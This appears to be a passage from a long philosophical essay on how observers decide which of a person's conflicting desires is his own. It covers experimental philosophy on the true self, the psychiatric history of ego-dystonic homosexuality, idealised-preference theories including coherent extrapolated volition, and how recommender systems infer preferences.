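Knobe and the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested a conflict of this kind in the third study of a 2014 paper. They randomly gave each participant one of two stories about a man called Mark, as Knobe describes in *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*. In the first, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and travels the world teaching people how to resist it. But he is attracted to men, and he openly calls this a personal struggle. In the second, Mark is a secular humanist who teaches that there is nothing wrong with being gay and coaches people to overcome their prejudices. But he feels disgust towards gay people, and he is just as open about it.

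The participants then said whether Mark's belief was part of his true self, and whether they themselves were liberal or conservative. In both stories a considered belief conflicts with a feeling, but the belief condemns homosexuality in one and accepts it in the other. This lets the experiment distinguish several ways in which observers might be judging:

| Where observers look for the true self | Is the evangelical's belief part of it? | Is the humanist's belief part of it? |
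|---|---|---|
| In what Mark believes on reflection | Yes | Yes |
| In what Mark spontaneously feels | No | No |
| In what the observer thinks good, if the observer is liberal | No | Yes |
| In what the observer thinks good, if the observer is conservative | Yes | No |

The answers matched the last two rows. Liberals tended to say that the humanist's belief belonged to his true self and the evangelical's didn't, and conservatives tended to say the reverse. Knobe reports that "the overwhelming majority" of liberals counted the humanist's belief as part of his true self. He describes the other results only as tendencies, so many people may have disagreed with their own side.

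The question was also a little ambiguous. When Knobe tried it on an audience, he told one listener to say yes if both the belief and the feeling are part of Mark's true self. His reply to another implied that people who don't believe in true selves should say no. So a conservative who said yes about the evangelical's belief may have thought, like Millman, that the attraction was just as much a part of him. But people with either of these views would answer the same way in both stories, so the ambiguity doesn't explain why the answers reversed.

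### A larger test of the same idea

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the paper's first two studies with 803 Americans recruited online. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the data came in. They did not repeat Study 3, partly because it involves religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. A database of replications, FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, lists no other attempt to replicate the paper, so the evidence for the finding about the evangelical still comes only from the original study.

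In Study 1, each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a change in which computer a person preferred. There were two sets of stories, and a character who improved in one set got worse in the other. Each participant received one set. For each change, participants said whether it came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. On average they credited the true self with 2.72 of the four good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. When the change concerned alcoholism, 65 per cent attributed a change for the better to the true self, and 35 per cent did so for a change for the worse.

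This is only a tendency. For one character, a boss, the published counts show the opposite, with 44 per cent choosing the true self when he changed for the better and 59 per cent when he changed for the worse. Good and bad changes also differ in more than their morality. For example, giving up drink usually takes a long effort and taking it up does not, and observers might reasonably think the effort reveals more about someone.

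Study 2 avoids part of this problem by comparing how different observers judge the same change. Four of the changes were meant to appeal to conservatives: homosexual to heterosexual, unpatriotic to patriotic, atheist to religious, and promiscuous to monogamous. The other four, which included sexist to egalitarian and denying global warming to supporting the environment, were meant to appeal to liberals. WORLD's *The real me* quotes a version of the first item, about a man who used to be homosexual, is now married to a woman, and no longer has sex with men. Participants rated how much they agreed that something deep within him had always been calling him to stop, and that his true self then emerged.

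On a nine-point scale, the average ratings in the replication were:

| Observers | Changes that appeal to liberals | Changes that appeal to conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Lee and Feldman measure the effect of political outlook by partial eta squared, which is the variation an effect accounts for divided by that variation plus whatever remains unexplained. Here, each observer's score is their average rating of the conservative changes minus their average rating of the liberal ones. Partial eta squared is the share of the variance in these scores that goes with being liberal or conservative. It was .35 in the replication, compared with .04 in the original study of 201 people. So in the replication an observer's politics accounted for about a third of the variance, which is a lot for one crude label but leaves most of it unexplained.

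It isn't clear why the effect grew so much. The original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative, whereas Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent or something else and left those 171 people out of this comparison, which could have sharpened the contrast. But the figure was still .34 when they used a seven-point political scale and included all 803 people. They also used a different rating scale and collected their data in 2022, when Americans may have judged such changes more politically than a decade earlier.

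The two groups disagreed much more about the conservative changes (by 1.74 points) than about the liberal ones (0.54). This fits the idea that observers follow their own values, because most conservatives presumably also approve of two of the liberal changes: from greedy to generous, and from vandalising abortion clinics to leaving them alone.

### Values, endorsement or depth

These results fit Knobe's explanation of Sandra's case, that people see the true self in whatever they themselves think good. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, add that many other things may affect these judgements. Knobe suspects that the habit extends beyond judgements about people. For example, if an academic paper has one valuable idea among a lot of pointless material, readers tend to think the paper is really about that idea.

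Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* responds to the suggestion that observers are simply flattering human nature, and themselves along with it, by pointing out that people also see good true selves in others. Lee and Feldman's participants, asked directly, rated the goodness of their own true selves at 83 out of 100 and the average person's at 72. Vanity may explain why they rated themselves higher, but not why they rated the average person so highly.

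Social norms also explain observers' judgments poorly. In Study 2, people who thought a change was in line with social norms attributed it slightly more to the true self, with correlations of 0.21 for the liberal changes and 0.16 for the conservative ones.

#### Endorsement

A more serious rival explanation is that observers look for the desire the person endorses. Newman and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Knobe and Roedder that holds endorsement fixed. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels pulled towards racial discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race at the expense of others but sometimes feels pulled towards equality and acts on that. In both versions, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull.

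People tended to say that the first Jim does not value discrimination, which he is drawn to, but that the second does value equality, which he is drawn to. Neither Jim endorses his pull, so these answers suggest that people don't think valuing something requires endorsing it. Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment and also asked about Jim's true self. They conclude that people count a pull as one of Jim's values when they think it comes from his true self, and that people think it does when the pull is good.

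This is strong evidence against the view that people ordinarily identify the real desire by which one the agent endorses. Knobe suggests that this view looked right to philosophers because of the examples they used. In everyday life, people who reject one of their own urges are usually rejecting a bad one, so an observer who sides with the good desire will usually also side with the endorsed one, as in Mimi's case.

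#### Depth of feeling

Depth is harder to rule out as an explanation. Knobe describes a student who longs to study one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but always concludes on reflection that she should concentrate on another. Nobody has a moral view about which subject she should choose. Knobe says most people think the longing is closer to her true self, though he gives no figures. If he is right, observers give some weight to strong spontaneous feelings when they have no moral view about the choice. The results of Study 1 also suggest that something besides goodness matters, because people credited the true self with more of the bad changes than the neutral ones. Becoming cruel may seem to reveal something deeper about a person than buying a different computer does.

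Liberals and conservatives might use the same test of depth but disagree about the facts. As Knobe describes it, conservatives think the evangelical picked up his attraction from other people or from society, and liberals think the same about his Christian belief. The origin of sexual attraction is a factual question, and someone who thinks sexual attraction is fixed early in life has a reason to call it deep, whatever their moral views.

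To test this, researchers could tell every participant that Mark's attraction began when he was twelve and has never wavered, and see whether the political gap shrinks. I expect it would shrink somewhat but not disappear. The gap in Study 2 averages over patriotism, religion and the environment as well as homosexuality, and it would be a strange coincidence if each side thought its own values run deepest in everyone. Still, researchers can't randomly assign people to be liberal or conservative, so these studies don't prove that values cause the whole gap.

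#### Whether the observers are wrong

Observers may still be right about Mark or Larry. A juror who dislikes the defendant may reach the right verdict, though we would want to check it. Similarly, liberals may be right that the evangelical's belief isn't part of his true self, even if they think so only because they disagree with it.

If there is a fact about Mark's true self, at least one side must be wrong. The experiments can't show which, because Mark is invented and the researchers had no independent measure of his true self. The experiments also don't refute Frankfurt or Watson, who were trying to say what makes a desire someone's own, since the public could be wrong about that. But they do weaken the argument that such a theory is right because it fits our intuitions about addicts, since readers' disapproval of heroin could produce the same intuitions.

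### Unwanted homosexuality as a diagnosis

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association voted to stop classifying homosexuality in itself as a mental disorder, but it kept a diagnosis for gay people who, like Larry, were troubled by their orientation or wanted to change it. DSM-III, the 1980 edition of its diagnostic manual, called this "ego-dystonic homosexuality". A desire is ego-dystonic if it clashes with how the person wants to be.

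The diagnosis had two criteria. The patient had to complain that weak or absent heterosexual arousal interfered with heterosexual relationships he wanted. He also had to say that his homosexual arousal was unwanted and persistently distressing. Larry seems to meet the second criterion, but he would meet the first only if he wanted a relationship with a woman.

Two men with the same attraction could therefore differ in whether they had a disorder, depending on what they wanted to want. But the Association had already decided which kind of attraction could count as a disorder when it was unwanted. DSM-III had no matching diagnosis for a straight man who wished he were gay, or for a priest distressed by his attraction to women.

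DSM-III attributed ego-dystonic homosexuality to negative social attitudes towards homosexuality that the patient had absorbed. The American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis from the revised edition, DSM-III-R, in 1987. It explained that some people took the category to mean that homosexuality was itself a disorder, that almost all gay people in the United States first go through a phase in which their homosexuality is unwelcome to them, and that clinicians had rarely used the diagnosis. "Persistent and marked distress" about one's sexual orientation remained as an example under a miscellaneous heading until DSM-5 in 2013.

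The World Health Organization took longer. ICD-10, the version of its disease classification that member states endorsed in 1990, no longer listed homosexuality as a disorder but included "egodystonic sexual orientation". This applied to people whose orientation was not in doubt but who wished it were different because of associated psychological or behavioural problems, and who might seek treatment to change it. Formally, it also covered heterosexuals. ICD-11, which member states adopted in 2019 and which took effect in 2022, has no such category. The experts who recommended the change argued that the distress largely reflects rejection and discrimination, that the category had little use in treatment or research, and that doctors could diagnose any depression or anxiety without it.

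Stigma explains a lot about this distress, but it can't be the whole reason for dropping the diagnosis. Addicts also suffer from stigma, and addiction is still in both manuals, presumably because it does harm even without stigma. But that distinction works only if the attraction itself doesn't count as a harm, and Larry's parents would say it does.

Removing the diagnosis also didn't settle whether Larry's wish is his own. Martin would still rather not be attracted to men, even after years in a tolerant city. He has no disorder under ICD-11, and his wish may be sincere. The change means only that a psychiatrist can no longer treat the conflict as a symptom of a separate illness.

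### Using people's judgements as evidence

Since behaviour alone doesn't show which of Larry's desires is his own, an observer might ask a panel of judges and treat the majority's answer as correct. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 per cent of liberals and 30 per cent of conservatives say Larry's attraction to Ted is his real desire. A panel of 80 liberals and 20 conservatives would then decide that it is, by 62 to 38. A panel of 20 liberals and 80 conservatives would decide that it isn't, by the same margin, even though nothing about Larry had changed.

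A bigger panel would average out the judges' random mistakes, but not a value that most of them share. Close agreement may even be misleading, since a panel of like-minded people could be nearly unanimous. Armstrong and Mindermann thought people so often agree about what others want because they share certain assumptions, and these seem to include moral ones.

Expert records have the same weakness. American psychiatric files from 1985 could have listed a man like Larry with a sexual disorder. Files from 2025 might list him with depression or not include him at all. Anyone who took the labels at face value would mistake a change in the diagnostic manual for a change in such men.

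The observer could ask judges narrower questions, such as how long Larry has felt the attraction, what he has given up because of it, and whether he would still want to lose it if his parents approved. Liberals and conservatives could more easily agree about these, and someone could check some of the answers against Larry's life. The observer could then ask separately which desire the judges think is better, and report how the answers differ between groups. The remaining disagreement would still matter to anyone deciding how to help Larry, but the observer would record it as a disagreement among the judges instead of a fact about him.

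## What a person would want with more knowledge and reflection

People judging which desire is really Larry's tend to rely on their own values. An observer could instead ask what Larry would want if he knew more and had reflected more. People do something like this when they say that a friend wouldn't want a job if she knew what the boss was like.

Extrapolation turns this habit into a procedure with three parts: a starting set of desires, a list of permitted changes, and a rule for determining the result. The friend starts with her wish for the job, the permitted change is learning about the boss, and the rule is to take whatever she would then choose. Each part is harder to specify for Larry. The starting set might or might not include his disgust. The permitted changes might include only learning facts, or also spending a year in a tolerant city. The result could be what the improved Larry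 would want for himself, or what he would want for Larry as he is now.

### The fully informed adviser

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed using the improved person as an adviser. On his account, what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. An informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

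The improved person's role as an adviser matters because what he wants for himself can differ from what he wants for the actual person. A Larry who knew everything would not want to read a book about gay Christians, because he would already know what was in it, but he might still want the actual Larry to read it.

Railton's definition, like Lewis's account of valuing, includes a desire about a desire, but the higher-order desire belongs to the adviser. Larry's own wish to lose his attraction is one thing the adviser considers. The adviser also knows whether the programme works, how Larry's parents would take the news, and what a life with Ted would feel like. If the programme does nothing, he will presumably advise Larry against paying for it. If it works perfectly, the facts may not be enough to decide what to advise, because the adviser starts out with the same conflict as Larry and full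 information doesn't include a rule for resolving it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first task of a future superintelligent AI should be to extrapolate what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request but not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

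Yudkowsky asks what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He adds that we should imagine people growing up further together, and that the AI should act only where the resulting wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement is not a simple majority vote.

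Knowing more only corrects Fred's beliefs about the boxes. Second-order desires matter directly when we imagine a person as more the person he wished he were, because his wishes about himself determine which of his other desires survive. In another example, Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, telling himself that Steve is a danger to others. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes do not include killing Steve.

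He also measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree, as Fred would about the diamond. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, the person would find it incomprehensible. If Larry's parents already knew about his attraction and didn't mind, an extrapolation from that fact would be short. An extrapolation to a Larry who sees nothing wrong with loving a man would be at least medium.

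Yudkowsky thinks that people who help their friends should act only on wishes close to the ones their friends already have, because we predict others badly and are too eager to run their lives. For example, if Larry has heard Ted's arguments and still disagrees, Ted can't claim to be acting on Larry's behalf. Yudkowsky would let an AI that could inspect Larry's mind go further, but it would need much stronger evidence to push people towards an outcome than to stop them from doing something they would regret.

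### Whether Larry changes first or learns first

Yudkowsky's conditions can give different results depending on the order in which we apply them. We can suppose that Larry is mistaken in believing that homosexuality is wrong, and that he wishes to lose the attraction only because of this belief.

Suppose he first becomes the person he wishes to be and loses the attraction. He then learns there was never anything wrong with it. He no longer has a reason to be rid of it, but he may have no reason to bring it back either, since there are plenty of harmless things he has no desire to do. He might regret the loss if he thought he would have been happier with Ted, or he might be content.

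Now suppose that he learns first. He stops believing that the attraction is wrong, so he stops wishing to lose it. Turning him into the person he wishes to be then leaves the attraction in place.

| | Attracted to men? | Thinks it is wrong? | Wishes to lose the attraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After changing, then learning | No | No | No |
| After learning, then changing | Yes | No | No |

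Both improved Larrys are well informed and free of inner conflict, so we can't choose between them by looking for a mistake or contradiction in either.

Alternating between the two kinds of improvement doesn't remove the problem, because the result still depends on which comes first. Suppose that each lesson halves the strength of Larry's belief, and each round of change removes a share of his remaining attraction equal to half the belief's current strength. After enough alternation, 29 per cent of the attraction remains if he starts with a round of change, and 58 per cent if he starts with a lesson.

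Yudkowsky's essay offers some support for both orders. He would ask early on whether Fred wants a given desire included in the extrapolation at all, and Larry as he is now would exclude the attraction. But Yudkowsky also points out that we wouldn't want to want some things if we knew more. In the example of Steve, he checks that Fred's hope of becoming free of hatred would survive learning that some of Fred's other beliefs are myths, and Larry's wish would fail a similar check.

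Larry does better to learn before his desires change, but Mimi may do better to lose her craving first. Railton's adviser needs vivid information, which for Mimi would include exactly how good heroin feels. If she learned this while she still had the craving, she might decide that nothing else was worth having. She could consider the same information more calmly once the craving was gone. To know which order suits each person, we would already need a view about which of their desires to protect.

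#### Who decides which beliefs are false

The example depends on Larry's moral belief being false. If his parents are right, learning more will confirm the belief, and he will lose the attraction in either order. He will also lose it in either order if moral beliefs are neither true nor false, unless his belief rests on a factual error.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes rules for AI systems that influence people's preferences. Its rule about correcting mistaken beliefs covers factual errors but not moral disagreement. This keeps the designers' ethics out of the correction, but it also leaves Larry's belief in place even if that belief is false.

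Yudkowsky would have the AI predict what people would come to think after more knowledge and argument, rather than give it a list of moral truths. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a system and sincerely feared they might be mistaken, and he says he follows that advice himself. He imagines they would accept extrapolation too, because they would expect everyone to eventually accept Islam. Ted and Larry's parents might also agree to extrapolation, each expecting to win, but they would start arguing again as soon as someone had to choose which books Larry reads and in what order.

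### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an agent's behaviour alone is not enough to identify its reward function. Armstrong later proposed constructing a utility function with the help of explicit assumptions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that interviewed him, describes his method in its show notes as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the definitions and assumptions and an AI does most of the inferring. The aim is an "adequate" utility function rather than a uniquely correct one.

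Armstrong's method starts from what he calls partial preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes these as simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. For example, Larry might think that an evening with Ted would be nicer than an evening alone while picturing the city. The method sorts partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating how it combines them after each level. The result is a utility function over whole histories of the world.

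The top level can change which desire wins. Suppose Larry's attraction has a strength of 3 and his wish to lose it a strength of 1. With equal weights, the attraction wins. If Larry also thinks his considered wishes about himself should count four times as much as his impulses, the wish wins by 4 to 3. If he thinks wishes he acquired out of fear shouldn't count, and this wish is one of them, the attraction wins again. If he has no opinion on how to weigh his desires, the method's designer has to choose the weights.

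In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, co-written with Armstrong, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to compare their strengths. Larry might feel the attraction every day and think about his wish only on Sundays, yet still care more about the wish.

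A preference may also fail to cover a new situation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes Armstrong's later work on extending concepts sensibly when circumstances change, such as deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Suppose Larry has always wanted to be a good husband, and he learned what a husband is in a town where men married only women. If he later comes to think that men can marry each other, his old wish may not determine whether marrying Ted would fulfil it.

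### Who chooses the improvements

Many theories define a person's idealised preferences as those he would have with full information, careful reflection, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues claim that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they might not want to be judged by what they would say after long, calm reflection. If Larry feels most himself when he is with Ted, calm reflection is not a neutral test of what he wants.

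The claim is too strong for some conditions. Fred can benefit from learning where the diamond is without having any opinion about his own desires, because he already wants the diamond and the information helps him get it. But Larry's conflict would remain even if he knew every relevant fact, so resolving it through calm, empathy or consistency needs some other justification.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers three possible sources of that justification and finds problems with each. We could try to choose the procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information looks like the best candidate for such a procedure, but it doesn't determine how to settle conflicts, and the result may depend on the order in which someone learns things, as it does with Larry.

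We could use the person's actual attitudes towards procedures, but these may conflict too. Larry might want a priest's guidance on Sunday and Ted's on Friday. This approach also puts his current views about procedures beyond criticism. If he now thinks that a good man avoids certain books, the extrapolation will exclude them, and he will never find out what he would have thought of them.

Using the procedure that Larry would choose if he were idealised is circular, because we would already have to know how to idealise him. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to use the best one to vote on which to adopt. Requiring only that a procedure produce someone who approves of it would let far too many procedures pass. A year at a religious retreat might lead Larry to trust retreats, and a year with Ted might lead him to trust what he learned from Ted.

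Someone therefore has to choose a starting point. A commenter on *A theory of human values*, a post about Armstrong's approach, argues that control must eventually pass to a reflection procedure specified in advance. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He didn't much mind, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That attitude is reasonable for choosing among good futures, but it doesn't help an observer work out whether Larry values being with men.

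Extrapolation can still be useful where the different versions agree. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks. Both of the improved Larrys in the table have stopped thinking that homosexuality is wrong, so both would presumably want the actual Larry to be less ashamed, and neither would want his neighbours to shun gay couples. They disagree only about whether he should be attracted to men. (If Larry's parents wrote the procedure, of course, its versions of Larry might agree on something quite different.)

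When idealised versions of a person disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose which of them to listen to. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply reject that self. If he is right, part of what Larry values may not be settled until Larry decides, in which case even better inference would not let an observer discover it earlier.

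### Whether the adviser deserves to be heard

Even if everyone agreed on a procedure, we could still ask why its result should matter to Larry. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that the fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare a life with Ted and a life of sincere religious celibacy, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what the devout life is like may be never having seriously pictured the alternative, and someone who remembers living with Ted can't have that experience. The adviser could live one life, forget it, live the other, and then recover both sets of memories. But he would still have a particular character when he compared them, and it would affect how he judged each life.

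One reply is that Larry doesn't need perfect information. He could talk to men who have lived each way and correct his more obvious mistakes. This makes the adviser useful in practice, but it gives up the claim that what is good for Larry is whatever a fully informed adviser would want for him. An adviser who knows only a bit more than Larry may be wrong about what is good for him.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that someone who had absorbed all this information might be so different from the actual person that his opinions would carry no special authority. Carlsmith gives an extreme example, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. For reasons the present Carlsmith couldn't understand, this being would prefer a universe of tiny mirrored machines to a world of happy puppies. Carlsmith is not sure whether the being sees something precious that he can't, or has become an alien.

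Railton has a partial answer, because his adviser says only what he would want for the actual person. The galaxy-sized Carlsmith could want mirrors for himself and puppies for the original Carlsmith. But such a being might find ordinary human life boring or pitiful, and that might affect its advice. Larry has more reason to trust an adviser who still cares about what Larry cares about, which requires keeping some of Larry's present desires fixed. If those include his faith, the adviser will probably support his wish.

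David Enoch raised a third objection in 2005, about why we should idealise at all. If we want to know the time, we trust someone who can clearly see an accurate watch, because he is more likely to be right. Railton can't justify his conditions this way, because on his theory the adviser's wishes make something good for Larry, so there is no independent fact for the adviser to detect. It is therefore unclear why informed wishes should count for more than the ones Larry has.

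Sobel and others have replied to Enoch that information matters because a desire is for something in particular, and someone with false beliefs may be pursuing something else. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Taking it to the park doesn't give Alfred what he wants. This reply seems right, but Carlsmith thinks Alfred's is the only one of his eight examples in favour of idealising that clearly fits the pattern. In another, Harriet has a sadistic desire to see a colleague fail and wishes she didn't, but she may have no false beliefs about what she would be getting. The reply justifies telling Larry that his parents would forgive him, but not removing his attraction or his wish.

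### Learning one's own values

Enoch's objection would lose its force if a person's values were something he could be right or wrong about. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people at least think of values this way. Someone might say "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but that was my father's idea", which sounds like correcting a mistake. In their view, the brain treats its reward signals, roughly the feelings that things are good or bad, as evidence about what the person values.

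In their example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. When he hears that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Then he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, so the feeling is weak evidence of his values, and he partly returns to his first opinion.

Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose that it rains on 3 nights in 10, that a sprinkler runs on 3 nights in 10 regardless of the rain, and that either one always wets the path. If the path is wet, the chance that it rained is 59 per cent. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain drops back to 30 per cent. Similarly, Larry's disgust at the thought of sex with a man could come from his values or his upbringing. Once he knows that his upbringing would have produced the disgust anyway, the disgust is weaker evidence that he values avoiding such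 sex.

This view also bears on whether Larry should change or learn first. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence leads to the same conclusion in any order. But losing the attraction removes a source of evidence, so if Larry has values to discover, he has a good reason to find out what they are before he alters any of his desires.

Readers questioned whether there are values to discover. One argued that a man who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about his values. Values can also change, as wine does in a barrel, so a new value need not have been there all along. Wentworth and Lorell reply that they claim only that people reason as if they had such values. They leave open whether the values exist.

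Another reader asked how anyone could tell a built-in reaction from a value. Larry could explain away his disgust as the product of his upbringing, but he could just as easily explain away his attraction as something his body does whatever he values. Wentworth and Lorell have no general test for when to treat a reaction as a distortion. They compare values to the temperature of a gas, which is a useful quantity even though the speeds of the particles never completely determine it. But the remaining uncertainty about the gas is tiny, while the uncertainty about Larry's values can leave the whole dispute unsettled, because what he concludes from his feelings depends on which of them he already considers distortions.

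### Judging by later endorsement

An observer could also wait and see what Larry thinks afterwards. Kanwal and Tran include a test of this kind, which they call reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events, including how Larry's preferences change, and let θ be his preferences at the end. D(τ; θ) is his dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by θ. It is high if he would prefer some readily available alternative. The course of events passes if

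D(τ; θ) < ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction we are prepared to tolerate.

This test accounts for regret and allows for things that are unpleasant at the time, such as Mimi's withdrawal from heroin. But the process Larry is judging may also have produced the preferences he uses to judge it. Suppose the programme works and leaves him grateful, with a dissatisfaction of 0.1. If nobody had interfered, he would have kept the attraction and some regrets, with a dissatisfaction of 0.4. If ε is 0.2, the programme passes and leaving him alone fails. The test would give the same result if the programme had produced his gratitude directly, without improving his life.

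Besides using this test, Kanwal and Tran limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. A sudden conversion would exceed the limit on speed. The limit on total influence applies to the sum of the differences from the baseline at every step, so a slow conversion might exceed it. For example, a lasting shift of size 1 would reach a total limit of 10 in ten steps.

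These limits would restrain a good teacher as well as a manipulative programme. They also depend on the baseline. Introducing Larry to happy gay couples counts as influence if the baseline is his life at home, but if the baseline is the life he would have in a tolerant city, keeping him at home counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction, and that someone must make further value judgements about which changes are improvements. Their paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments, and it leaves the baseline, the limits and the measure of dissatisfaction for others to choose.

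We might require Larry's approval of a process both before and after it, so that the process can't create all of the approval. In his case, this makes matters worse. The programme passes, because he wants it now and would be glad of it later. He may refuse to read anything that defends homosexuality because he thinks it would corrupt him, and then the reading fails, even though he would be glad of it afterwards.

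It may be more useful to ask Larry how he is willing to have his preferences change. Franklin and colleagues call views about this preference-change preferences. They give subliminal influence as an example of a method people have reason to reject, since people can't understand why they have the preferences that result. Larry might accept argument and experience but not conditioning. That would rule out a programme that used conditioning, even if he was grateful afterwards. If he applied the same standard to his childhood, it would count against some of what his parents did.

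## Systems that learn what people want from their behaviour

Larry's phone could give an observer a much longer record of his behaviour than Ted's twenty invitations. Social media companies log which posts he opens and how long he looks at each one, and they use this record to choose what he sees next. They do this with a recommender, which *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines as an algorithm that selects which items from a large set to show a user.

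*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether such programs help or hinder people in being themselves, summarises their account of how one works. The program first removes items that break the site's rules. It then narrows the rest, perhaps millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores each one and finally reorders the list so that, for example, one person's posts don't fill the top.

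### How a recommender scores a video

Brown reproduces a simplified formula for the score, where P stands for a predicted probability:

Value = 1·P(like) + 3·P(comment) + 10·P(share) + 4·(expected viewing time) − 6·P(fake account) − 7·P(low-quality news) − 10·P(clickbait)

The first four terms predict what the user will do. The other three lower the score of items the site's operators want to discourage. The program bases its predictions mostly on how users with similar histories responded to similar posts.

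Suppose that the program is choosing between a video of two men's wedding and a cookery video for Larry. The predictions in this table are invented, and each is followed by the points it adds or subtracts:

| Term | Weight | Wedding video | Cookery video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.50 |
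| Viewing time (minutes) | 4 | 0.50 → 2.00 | 0.20 → 0.80 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 → −0.06 | 0.01 → −0.06 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 → −0.50 | 0.02 → −0.20 |
| **Score** | | **1.59** | **1.40** |

Larry would hardly ever like or share the wedding video, because other people could see that he had. But he would probably watch it for half a minute, which is enough to rank it first. The formula doesn't give a unit for viewing time, so this example assumes minutes. If the program counted in seconds with the same weight, the half minute would add 120 points and outweigh everything else in the score.

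### What the score leaves out

Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He may like such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught his eye, and he may think watching it was a waste of time. He may have hated it. Or he may not have been watching, because his wife had started talking to him. The program records twelve seconds in every case. Brown also doubts that stopping at a flashy video counts as a decision.

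Larry might likewise watch the wedding video with longing or with disgust, or to check whether he knows the couple. Even if the program could detect his longing, that wouldn't reveal his wish not to feel it. Brown concludes that recommenders cannot track second-order desires and therefore frustrate them by design.

Clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of second-order desires, but companies can also see people block accounts, set time limits and delete apps, which is better evidence. Ignoring a second-order desire is also not always the same as working against it. Someone who is happy to like cookery videos loses nothing when the program ignores how he feels about liking them. The harm comes when a person's viewing conflicts with what he wants to want, because the program's score then rewards the viewing.

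### Feeds that seem to know a user's sexuality

Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. In his invented example, Hao, a bisexual man in his forties, has been with his wife since his early twenties and seldom thinks about his attraction to men. He notices how many posts in his feed address LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his own behaviour must resemble theirs, and starts wanting to explore his bisexuality.

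One journalist's account and one invented example can't show how often this happens. They also can't show how often a feed suggests the wrong thing, because people who ignored a misleading playlist have nothing to report.

Netflix may not have inferred House's desires. A program can predict that she will watch a series because people with similar viewing histories watched it, without estimating whom she is attracted to. Brown says the groups such a program finds need not match any category that people recognise. In 2018, black Netflix users noticed that the films it suggested to them often had several black characters. Brown regards this as a side effect of predicting what people would watch.

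The similarity may also have little to do with desire. Hao might live in the Castro, a part of San Francisco with many LGBTQ+ residents, and the program might be using his location. In another of Brown's cases, Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim, sees many posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she still behaves like one, and she limits contact with her conservative relatives. If the feed reflected only her London address, it has led her to want to overcome a tendency she doesn't have.

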